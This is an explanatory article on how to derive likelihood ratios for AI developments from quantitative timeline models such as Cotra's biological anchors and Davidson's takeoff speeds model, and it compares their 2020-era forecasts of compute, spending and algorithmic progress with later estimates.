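# Deriving likelihood ratios for AI developments from quantitative timeline models

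## What a timeline model can say about a single AI development

A timeline model is a set of equations and uncertain parameters that yields a probability distribution for when AI will reach a stated level. In some models that level is AI that could take over all the programming at an AI company, and in others it is AI whose effect on the world would rival that of the industrial revolution. To estimate the arrival date, a model has to represent how AI progresses in the years before it, so it also yields probabilities for events that can be checked sooner, such as whether AI reaches a given test score by next summer.

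Suppose an AI system scores 80% on a hard benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) by the end of next June. A likelihood ratio measures how much that result should shift the odds towards early arrival. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to name events of this sort in advance. They write that if AI systems can finish software projects of several weeks on their own, the assumptions behind longer timelines "would require revision".

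### Arrival distributions and odds

The calculation starts from an arrival distribution, which is the probability a model or a person assigns to each possible arrival date. A well-known source is biological anchors, a model that the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* summarises the model's output as a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The remaining 20% or so covers later dates and the possibility that transformative AI never arrives.

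A single AI development can shift a timeline model's forecast by degrees only if the model gives a distribution over dates. A single curve gives every observation a probability of one or zero, so an observation either refutes it or leaves it unchanged. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) opens with an example from 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population did not become infinite.

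To ask about "early" arrival, someone has to pick a cut-off, say the start of 2036. That makes two hypotheses: early arrival, before the cut-off, and late arrival, after it or never. Each gives the observation some probability. If the benchmark score would turn up by June in 40% of early-arrival futures and 20% of late-arrival ones, the likelihood ratio is 40/20 = 2. In general it is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true:

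likelihood ratio = P(observation | early) / P(observation | late)

The vertical bar reads "given". Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on evidence, takes a simple form when the probabilities are written as odds:

odds of early against late, afterwards = likelihood ratio × odds beforehand

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability that arrival is early and we observe the score is P(early) × P(observation | early). For late arrival, it is P(late) × P(observation | late). Dividing the first product by the second gives the new odds of early versus late arrival.

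Someone who starts at even odds and applies a likelihood ratio of 2 ends at 2 to 1, a 67% chance of early arrival. Someone who starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, ends at 2 to 9, about 18%. The two remain far apart, as they should, because they disagreed before seeing the score.

If June passes without the score, an outcome with probability 60% under early arrival and 80% under late, the likelihood ratio is 0.75. That lowers even odds of early arrival to 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%. Anyone who would raise their probability of early arrival if the score appeared must lower it if the score doesn't appear. An impressive result may also provide almost no evidence about timing. If it occurs in 95% of early futures and 90% of late ones, the ratio is 1.06.

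### Counting runs

In a timeline model, the 40% and the 20% come from counting simulated histories. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives an example in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The model draws its uncertain parameters at random from triangular distributions, which have a lowest, a most likely and a highest value, and then projects AI progress forward from each draw. METR plots 40 of the resulting trajectories, and most of them reach 99% automation of AI research and development by the early to mid 2030s.

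Each trajectory is a run, a simulated history produced by drawing one value for every uncertain parameter. The Monte Carlo method estimates probabilities by making many runs and counting their outcomes. Forty runs are enough for a chart but too few to estimate a likelihood ratio reliably. With 20 runs in each group, 40% against 20% would mean eight runs against four, and a new set of draws could easily give six and six. A run takes little compute, so the solution is to make thousands.

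The likelihood ratio is the fraction of early runs (those where advanced AI arrives before the cut-off) in which the observation occurs, divided by the same fraction for late runs. If 4,000 of 10,000 runs are early and 6,000 are late, and the benchmark score is reached by June in 1,600 of the early runs and 1,200 of the late ones, the fractions are 40% and 20%, and the ratio is again 2. The fractions differ because the same random draws affect both outcomes. For example, a run with fast growth in computing power tends to reach both the benchmark score and advanced AI sooner.

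The ratio does not depend on the sizes of the groups, 4,000 and 6,000, so a reader who thinks the model gives early arrival far too much probability can still apply the ratio to their own odds. But the late group mixes runs in which arrival comes just after the cut-off with runs in which it comes in 2090 or never, and the 20% is an average over all of them, weighted by how often each occurs in the model. A reader who spreads late arrival differently, or who moves the cut-off, needs a new count.

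The forecasting group AI Futures Project published a similar count in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). It counted the runs in which, once AI had taken over AI research, better choice and interpretation of experiments was enough on its own to make each doubling of AI's boost to research speed take less time than the one before. This happened in 38% of all runs. In 17% of all runs, each doubling took less than 70% as long as the one before, a speedup at least as sharp as in the group's previous model. Among the runs in which AI became a superhuman programmer in 2027, 35% sped up that sharply.

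Dividing 35 by 17 gives about 2.1, which slightly understates the likelihood ratio because "all runs" includes the early ones. If one run in ten were early (an assumed figure), the rate among the rest would be 15% and the ratio 2.3. Nobody could observe this trait before the AI arrives, so it can't help with forecasting, but the same arithmetic applies to traits that people can observe beforehand.

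By November 2026, METR had estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters, had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They kept only the runs that matched the observed speed-up and checked when those runs reached the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI. The median date was February 2027, whereas Kokotajlo had given even odds of the milestone arriving before 2029.

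The strength of the evidence depends on how the matching runs are divided between early and late arrival, not on the overall 4%. In an example where the start of 2029 splits the runs into equal halves, 4% of all runs match the observation. If every match is in the early half, the observation has a probability of 8% given early arrival and 0% given late arrival, so late arrival is ruled out under the model. If the matches are spread evenly, both probabilities are 4% and the likelihood ratio is 1. The low overall probability is still a reason to doubt the model, and Lifland and colleagues looked for where theirs had gone wrong.

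### Judgement against simulation

Most people who revise their timelines never run a simulation. They estimate the two probabilities in their heads, or skip them and estimate the revision directly. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* explains that this requires understanding each hypothesis in enough mechanistic detail to work out what else would be true if it were. That is easy with a biased coin or a sick patient, because the world would otherwise look ordinary. A world in which AI research disappoints for thirty years is harder to imagine in detail, especially for someone who does not believe it will happen.

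Experts' conditional forecasts also tend to run the wrong way round for a likelihood ratio. In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. They then gave the probability of consequences such as a more than threefold increase in the rate of AI progress. That is the probability of the outcome given the test result, whereas the ratio needs the probability of the test result given the outcome. One can work backwards if the forecaster also states a probability without the supposition. A rise from 20% to 40% takes the odds from 1 to 4 up to 2 to 3, which implies a ratio of about 2.7. (Dividing 40 by 20 is the usual mistake.)

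When nobody writes the two probabilities down, it is hard to tell why people disagree about METR's November finding. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gathered the reactions of people who were rethinking their timelines, and also found many sceptics. A sceptic who says only "I haven't updated much" might distrust METR's measurement, think a slow future would produce the same speed-up, or accept a large ratio but apply it to very long odds.

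A timeline model keeps the probabilities consistent with each other. Every run has an arrival date and either contains the observation or doesn't, so the overall probability of the observation must lie between its probability in early-arrival runs and its probability in late-arrival runs. People who guess these three numbers separately can break that rule without noticing. The model's assumptions are also explicit, so a critic can change one and count again. Some judgement always stays outside the equations. One member of the AI Futures Project guessed that, among considerations beyond the explicit parameters, the biggest difference with Kokotajlo over when AI would fully automate coding was "a pure vibes-level difference".

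Counting cannot show that a model's assumptions are right. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project said that data supported only some of its model's parameter values and that the rest were intuitive guesses. Its improvements to the model since April of that year had moved the median date for fully automated coding about three to five years later, a bigger change than new evidence had produced over the same months. Part of the correction came from fixing a bug, and part from accounting for diminishing returns to research, which the project had overlooked. Any likelihood ratio from the April version would have carried those faults, however precisely it was calculated. Sarma and colleagues also find that the field lacks both resolved forecasts to calibrate against and independent validation of its influential models.

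### Three kinds of model

Unlike climate change, which has temperature, AI progress has no natural unit. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* connects this lack with the long reliance on intuition in timeline forecasts. Each kind of timeline model starts by adopting a unit.

Cotra's Biological anchors estimates the cost of the computation needed to train an AI system about ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when somebody could afford it. Training here means trial and error on a vast scale, so the cost grows with the size of the system and the length of each try. Karnofsky, writing around 2021, put it at roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth. In the model, computing then gets cheaper and budgets grow, towards $1 trillion and beyond, and the arrival date is when the budget covers the cost. Reviewers argued most over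 how long a "try" at the important tasks needs to be. The model doesn't include benchmark scores, so anyone who wants a likelihood ratio for one has to supply the link between the score and the model.

Other compute-centric models keep a training requirement of this kind and let AI help with its own development. The best known are Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. Both divide AI research into many tasks that AI gradually takes over, which speeds up the development of the next AI systems. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model originally pointed to 2040, but gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with the faster growth in computing and algorithms that actually occurred. These models make more predictions that can be checked along the way, such as how much AI is speeding up research in a given year.

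Task-horizon extrapolations measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, in human working time. The forecaster takes METR's record of that length, works out how quickly it doubles, and extends the trend to whatever length seems to mark the advanced level. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates, without much confidence in extending the trend that far, that with a doubling every 170 days AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. This kind of model is the closest to test results, but its weak point is the step from tests to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks, at 80% success, are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. If he is right, an observation could match the trend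 perfectly and still be poor evidence about arrival. Models can also combine approaches, as the AI Futures Model of December 2025 did when it used the task-length trend to set how much computation its coding milestone would require.

### The order of work

Whichever model one picks, the calculation goes through the same steps.

1. Choose a model, and fix the level of AI, the cut-off date and the exact result that will count as the observation. Doing this after the result is in makes it easy to pick a flattering cut-off.

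2. Add an observation model, the part of the calculation that turns a simulated state of AI into a probability for a measured result, including measurement error. The error can be large. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but that a plausible systematic error in the human working times shifted the task lengths themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. A true length of four hours could show up as less than two, or as more than nine.

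3. Compute the ratio. With measurement error in play, each run contributes a probability of the observation instead of a plain yes or no, and the ratio compares the averages of the two groups.

4. Condition on more data, which means revising the weights of the runs by how well each predicted what people observed. Multiplying separate ratios works only if the observations are independent within each hypothesis, and in AI they seldom are. When Lifland and colleagues added a second condition, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, their forecast moved later. Taken alone, a speed-up in May might have looked like one more sign of early arrival. Next to the November figure, it implied slower growth than most of the surviving runs contained. Forecasters often revise parameters by hand instead. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling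 time from 5.5 months to 4 after new METR results. He also cut the task length he thought automated coding would require from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. His median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid 2028.

5. Test the assumptions by changing them one at a time and counting again. This should include the form of the equations as well as the numbers in them.

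6. Check the result, starting with how many runs it rests on. If 4% of 10,000 runs match an observation, only 400 remain to be divided into early and late, and one of those groups may be nearly empty.

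## Compute-threshold models and how to run them forward

A compute-threshold model estimates when advanced AI will arrive by projecting when a developer could afford the amount of computation needed to train it, called the compute threshold. Biological anchors and Tom Davidson's takeoff speeds model both work this way. They measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs. Training GPT-3, a leading AI system of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

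Better algorithms complicate the count, because they let a developer train an equally good system with fewer operations. Modellers therefore work with effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If one operation in 2025 achieves as much as ten did in 2020, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 counts as 10²⁷. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson writes it as a product:

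effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

At a steady growth rate, the time to arrival is then a single division:

years to arrival = gap in orders of magnitude / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

The gap is the number of factors of ten between the largest run so far and the threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts it at about twelve for biological anchors, and puts the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected at 3.6-fold a year. The base-10 logarithm of 3.6 is 0.556, so the gap closes in 12/0.556, or about 22 years. Growth turned out to be about 10.7-fold a year, which gives 12/1.029, or about 12 years. Faster growth also means that an error in the threshold shifts the date less, since an extra factor of ten adds 1.8 years at 3.6-fold growth and just under one year at 10.7-fold.

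Biological anchors replaces the fixed gap with a probability distribution, and the steady growth rate with rates that slow over the century.

### Six estimates of the threshold

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a single transformative model using the algorithms of 2020. Nobody had trained one, so she started from biology and set out six hypotheses, or anchors. Three of them, which carry 65% of the weight between them, assume a neural network somewhat more powerful than a human brain. They share a formula:

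training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the network performs per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much as a person does in one second. Cotra's central value is 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Her central value is 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. K × P^α is the number of pieces of experience the network has to learn from. H, the horizon length, is the length of each piece in subjective seconds.

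In a worked example elsewhere in the report, Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With those values and a one-year horizon (about 3 × 10⁷ seconds), the formula gives 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP, close to her median of 10³⁸ for long horizons. For shorter horizons, the formula gives results above her medians, by a factor of about 20 at 32 seconds, probably because she draws each input from a wide distribution instead of fixing it.

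The table lists all six anchors, with the assumptions about algorithmic progress that come into play later.

| Anchor | Source of the estimate | Median with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, scaled up | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | Neural network, H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
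| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, H from 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | Neural network, H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | Neural network, H from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
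| None of these | More than evolution needed | – | 10% | – | – |

For the lifetime anchor, a brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ operations. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because AI systems learn from far more data than people do. For example, AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, trained on some 10,000 human lifetimes of play. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any one time, each with roughly the nervous system of a nematode worm. Together they perform 10²⁵ operations a second, which comes to 10⁴¹ operations over 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution.

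Cotra also conditioned her distributions on nobody having yet built transformative AI. She reasoned that if AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP were enough, some company would probably have done it already. She set the probability of any threshold below 10²³ to zero, left thresholds above 10²⁷ alone, and scaled the penalty evenly in between. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability and the short-horizon anchor about 10%. The absence of transformative AI by 2020 therefore had a probability of about 0.7 under the lifetime anchor and 0.9 under the short-horizon anchor, a likelihood ratio of 0.78. So the low weight on the lifetime anchor comes mostly from other considerations.

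She made a similar argument against the genome anchor. A network with about a tenth of a mouse's brainpower might be able to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. Training it would cost about $200 million by the neural network formula, so it is no surprise that nobody had trained one. If the genome sets the number of parameters, training would cost only a little over $2 million, and somebody should have done so already.

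The final weights are still judgements. Cotra gave an 80% probability that the long-horizon anchor's amount of computation, or less, would be enough, but wrote that she could see how someone might say a third. She assumed that transformative AI does not arrive this century in the 10% of cases where even evolution's computation would not be enough.

### Horizon length and METR's time horizon

Cotra defined horizon length as the amount of data a system must process, on average, before one can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. The horizon is short for a language model if each prediction can be scored against the next word. If the model has to finish a research project before anyone can tell how well it did, the horizon may be months.

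Horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She argued for long horizons on the grounds that people pick up new skills much faster than systems trained by standard methods. Developers might therefore have to train a system to learn, as evolution did with animals, and evolution's feedback came about once a generation. Shorter horizons might be enough because human reviewers can reward steps that usually lead to success later, and long pieces of reasoning may break down into short ones. Most training will probably mix horizons, and the effective horizon then depends heavily on the mix. In one version of the calculation, Cotra assigned a fraction q of the data to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remained to the next shortest, and so on. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and multiplies the training compute by about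 150,000.

METR's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, gives Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes. Time horizon describes what a finished system can do, whereas Cotra's horizon length describes how much experience it takes to get one useful signal during training. The two can differ widely for the same system. A game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota program learned to play it well with a horizon length of about two minutes.

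The AI Futures Project's *Beyond the last horizon* traces the idea of horizons back to Cotra and notes that the definitions differ, but they are easy to confuse. The anchor based on seconds is the claim that training would need feedback only every few seconds or minutes and use around 10³¹ FLOP. Astral Codex Ten treats it as ruled out because AI systems already do most tasks that take people seconds. But if a system trained that way can do hours of work, that would, if anything, support the anchor.

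### When the computation becomes affordable

The other half of the model forecasts how much computation a developer can buy. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) sets out Cotra's spending assumptions. The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and this doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. After that it grows with GDP, at 3% a year. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* puts the 1% cap at about $200 billion, based on GDP at the time. In the model, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and, according to Epoch AI's summary, levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.

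The third forecast is algorithmic progress. Cotra counts it as a fall in the requirement, which comes to the same thing as a rise in effective compute. Starting from about 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2020, her assumptions produce these figures:

| Year | Spending on the largest run | Operations per dollar | Largest affordable run (FLOP) | Median requirement, medium horizon (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
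| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³³ |
| 2030 | $6 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10³² |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 2050 | $490 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10³² | 3 × 10³¹ |

The affordable run overtakes the medium-horizon median in about 2044. The same calculation gives about 2028 for the lifetime anchor, 2036 for short horizons, 2043 for the genome anchor and 2063 for long horizons. The affordable run does not reach the evolution anchor until the late 2070s at the earliest.

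These are only medians, and each anchor is a wide distribution. For any given year, the model takes the share of each anchor's distribution that lies within reach, multiplies it by the anchor's weight and adds up the results:

P(affordable by year t) = sum over anchors of (weight × share within reach in year t)

By 2050, the available compute reaches the medians of four anchors, which together carry 65% of the weight. It covers at least half of each of their distributions, so the total probability is at least 32.5%. The total is at most 77.5%, which is the full 65% plus half of the 25% on the long-horizon and evolution anchors, whose medians are still out of reach. Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar report that the full calculation gives about 46%, up from 8% by 2030. The probability for a single year is that year's total minus the previous year's, which averages 1.9 percentage points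 between 2030 and 2050.

The simple division gives earlier dates than this model because it uses a constant growth rate. For the long-horizon anchor, under Cotra's assumptions, effective compute grows 2.6-fold a year in 2025, with 10.7 orders of magnitude still to go. At a steady rate, that takes 25 years, until 2050. But in the model, spending reaches its cap in about 2042 and the algorithmic savings run out in about 2047. After that, only cheaper chips and a growing economy increase effective compute, by a combined 1.36-fold a year, so the date moves to 2063.

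The median is so sensitive to spending growth that using other people's forecasts of the inputs can move it by decades. Superforecasters' predictions in a 2022 tournament imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years and the price of computation halves every 4.1 years. When the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar used these figures in Cotra's model without changing her thresholds, the chance that the required computation would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median moved to around 2090. The difference in spending growth had the largest effect, outweighing the superforecasters' greater optimism about algorithms.

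To run biological anchors as a Monte Carlo simulation, one picks an anchor at random according to the weights, draws a compute threshold from its distribution, and finds the year in which an affordable training run reaches it. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the forecasts for price, algorithms and spending are single guesses with no uncertainty. Every simulation therefore has the same spending in 2030, whether transformative AI arrives in 2035 or 2095. If the observation is a $6 billion training run in 2030, it occurs in every simulation, so its likelihood ratio between early and late arrival is exactly 1. To get any other ratio, the forecaster has to replace those guesses with distributions.

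### AI that speeds up its own development

In biological anchors, AI has no effect on the economy or on research until the threshold is crossed. Davidson's takeoff speeds model, which he also calls the Full Takeoff Model, includes AI's effects in the years before that. It measures AI by the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, that AI could "readily" automate. A task counts as readily automatable if automating it would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. Arrival means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Open Philanthropy's report defines as AI that could readily perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

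Davidson's median threshold for AGI is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. His best guess is that AI able to perform 20% of tasks needs 10,000 times less, which would put it at 10³². He thinks the difference could plausibly be anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude. As effective compute climbs through that range, the share of tasks rises from 20% to 100%, and the simulation repeats the following steps:

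1. Spending, chip prices and algorithms determine the effective compute of the largest training run.

2. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can perform. The stock of chips determines how many copies can run, and so how much human work AI could replace.

3. Automation adds to the work that goes into software research, chip research and the wider economy. The tasks that AI can't yet do act as bottlenecks, so automating half the tasks in a field doesn't simply double its output.

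4. More research brings better algorithms and cheaper chips, though each further improvement is harder to find than the last. A larger economy can also pay for larger training runs. The next round starts from these higher values.

Davidson built up his estimate of the time from 20% to 100% of tasks in stages. Without any help from AI, effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by 0.4 once the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's AI chips. At an average of 0.5, closing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully lengthens this to about 12 years, and adding automation cuts it to about five.

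He then ran a Monte Carlo simulation over the uncertain inputs, which brought the median down to about three years. One simulation in ten gives less than 0.8 years, and one in ten gives more than 12.5. Part of the drop comes from a link between the threshold and the gap. If AGI needs only two orders of magnitude more compute than today's largest training run, the gap between 20% and 100% of tasks can't be four orders of magnitude. A low threshold also leaves more room to raise the largest training run's share of chips during the final stretch, so simulations in which AGI arrives early also tend to have a fast final stretch. A likelihood ratio for a milestone such as "AI could automate 20% of tasks by 2030" would include that effect, but anyone who treats the threshold and the speed of the final stretch as independent will miss it.

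Open Philanthropy's report gives a median of 2043 for AGI, ten years earlier than the 2053 median from biological anchors with the same distribution of thresholds. Davidson attributes the difference to three changes. His model allows more spending on the largest training run, includes the speed-up from automation, and lets developers reach full automation sooner by running AI systems on enormous amounts of computation after training.

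### What the models generate before arrival

The table shows what a forecaster can read off for each year of a run.

| Quantity | Biological anchors | Takeoff speeds model |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | Yes, the same in every run | Yes |
| Operations per dollar | Yes, the same in every run | Yes |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Yes, one fixed rate for each anchor | Yes |
| Size of the largest training run | Yes, the same in every run | Yes |
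| Share of cognitive tasks AI could automate | No | Yes |
| GDP | Only as an assumption of 3% growth | Yes |
| Score on a named benchmark | No | No |

The extra rows for the takeoff speeds model include GDP growing at 30% a year and AI that could automate 30% of research and development. Davidson says the model cannot directly predict milestones such as AI becoming superhuman at persuasion, though these may correlate with things it does predict.

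Even the share of automated tasks is hard to use as an observation. Open Philanthropy's report says that it would be hard to measure and that the list of tasks in the economy keeps changing. The model also leaves out the delay between developing an AI system and putting it to work, so a survey of what companies have automated would show a lower share than the simulation does for the same year. Unless the observation model allows for this gap, the survey will look like evidence for late arrival. To use a benchmark score, the forecaster has to estimate separately how scores rise with effective compute, using results from AI systems already tested on that benchmark.

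## Whether biological anchors can be checked before transformative AI arrives

Biological anchors combines a forecast of the largest training run a developer can afford each year with a guess at how large a run transformative AI requires. The forecast is six years old, and anyone can compare it with the training runs since then. The guess is harder to check, because nobody will learn which anchor comes closest until transformative AI exists, and the answer may be unclear even then. For example, if training transformative AI took the equivalent of 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, that amount would lie between the medians of the lifetime anchor (10²⁸) and the short-horizon anchor (10³¹), and both distributions are wide enough to include it.

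### The 2020 forecasts and the record

The table compares Cotra's 2020 assumptions with later estimates. Most of the later estimates come from two Epoch AI sources, *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) and *The least understood driver of AI progress* (published February 2026).

| Quantity | 2020 forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run in 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
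| Spending on a leading run, 2020 to 2025 | Grows 3- to 4-fold a year | Grows 3.5-fold a year |
| Operations per dollar | Grow 1.3-fold a year | Grow 1.5-fold a year since 2023 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Grows 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year | Grows 3-fold a year in older estimates, perhaps 10-fold in newer ones |
| Transformative AI | 8% chance by 2030 | Not yet |

Cotra's forecast for the largest training run was very close. She assumed $1 billion of spending at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, which gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In 2022 she raised her estimate of operations per dollar in 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, according to Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, because newer chips were faster, large companies paid less for them and developers kept them busier. The Grok 4 run would have cost $1.25 billion at her old estimate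 and about $130 million at her new one. If the new estimate is roughly right, her forecast was accurate partly by luck, because her overestimate of spending offset her underestimate of how much computation a dollar would buy.

The superforecasters did worse on spending, even though they had two more years of data. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but a run had passed that by 2023.

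A harder test of the spending forecast is under way. In Cotra's model, spending growth slows after 2025 to a doubling every two years, so spending in 2030 is about six times its 2025 level. Epoch AI thinks current trends can continue until 2030, and at 3.5-fold a year, spending would grow more than 500-fold. Even doubling every year would contradict the forecast, since spending would rise 32-fold.

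The absence of transformative AI so far does little to test the biological anchors model, which put most of its probability on dates decades away. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later compute-based model, does adjust its estimate of the compute required, because training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI.

That leaves algorithmic progress, which the forecast badly underestimated. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used a report card by John Crox to compare forecast and measured growth in effective compute. The forecast was 3.6-fold a year, and the measured figure was 10.7-fold. The measured figure combines 3.6-fold growth in physical computation with 3-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency. (The two 3.6-fold figures match by coincidence.) Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, which implies a forecast of roughly 2.8-fold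 growth in physical computation. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of 2.3 for algorithms and 1.3 for computation, so algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. If effective compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, the forecast rate takes 22 years. Correcting only the algorithms shortens that to 13 years, and correcting only the computation shortens it to 18.

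The 3.6 figure makes the model look slightly too accurate in later years and slightly too inaccurate in earlier ones. Cotra's inputs for 2025 onwards multiply to between 2.3 and 2.6, depending on the anchor. But between GPT-3 and the training run she predicted for 2025, physical computation alone grows four- to fivefold a year, which is very close to what happened.

Epoch AI has since raised its estimates. It puts growth in physical training compute at 5-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 in its summary. For software, which includes better data as well as better algorithms, its best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Multiplying the central figures gives 50-fold annual growth in effective compute, and the software interval alone gives a range of 10-fold to 250-fold. Alexander's 10.7 is now near the bottom of that range. If effective compute had grown 50-fold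 a year since 2020, it would close the gap of twelve orders of magnitude in 2027. At 250-fold a year it would have closed the gap in 2025, so either growth was slower than that for much of the period or the gap is larger than twelve orders of magnitude.

### Why algorithmic progress was so hard to forecast

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, which had set the standard in 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, with a halving every two to three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody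 can yet do so for the computation needed to train a transformative model, which might also need progress on several separate problems.

That adjustment explains only about a third of the miss, since even the raw 1.7 falls well short of 3. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task, because matching AlexNet was an easy one. Later work found that measured progress varies about tenfold between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers have already made the easiest gains.

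Cotra's caps on the total saving from better algorithms cause trouble too. Progress of 3-fold a year uses up the lowest of them, 100-fold, in a little over four years, so by 2024. At 10-fold a year, even the 100,000-fold cap on the evolution anchor lasts only until 2025. Anyone who feeds the measured rates into the model therefore has to raise the caps too, or the extra progress soon stops counting. (The caps apply to the cost of a transformative model, and the measurements to language models, so the data don't strictly refute them.)

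The estimates of 3 and 10 are too uncertain to settle what should replace 1.3. The 3-fold estimate has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64. Researchers infer these rates from released models, often without knowing how much computation went into them. The statistical model behind the 3-fold figure also assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given time. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could heavily bias the estimate, with the true growth rate perhaps as much as nine times slower.

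A more basic difficulty is that algorithmic progress may not be a separate input. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that earlier researchers estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models with and without various innovations. Together, the changes they removed were worth less than 10-fold, not counting the switch from LSTMs, an older neural network design, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of training, from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one.

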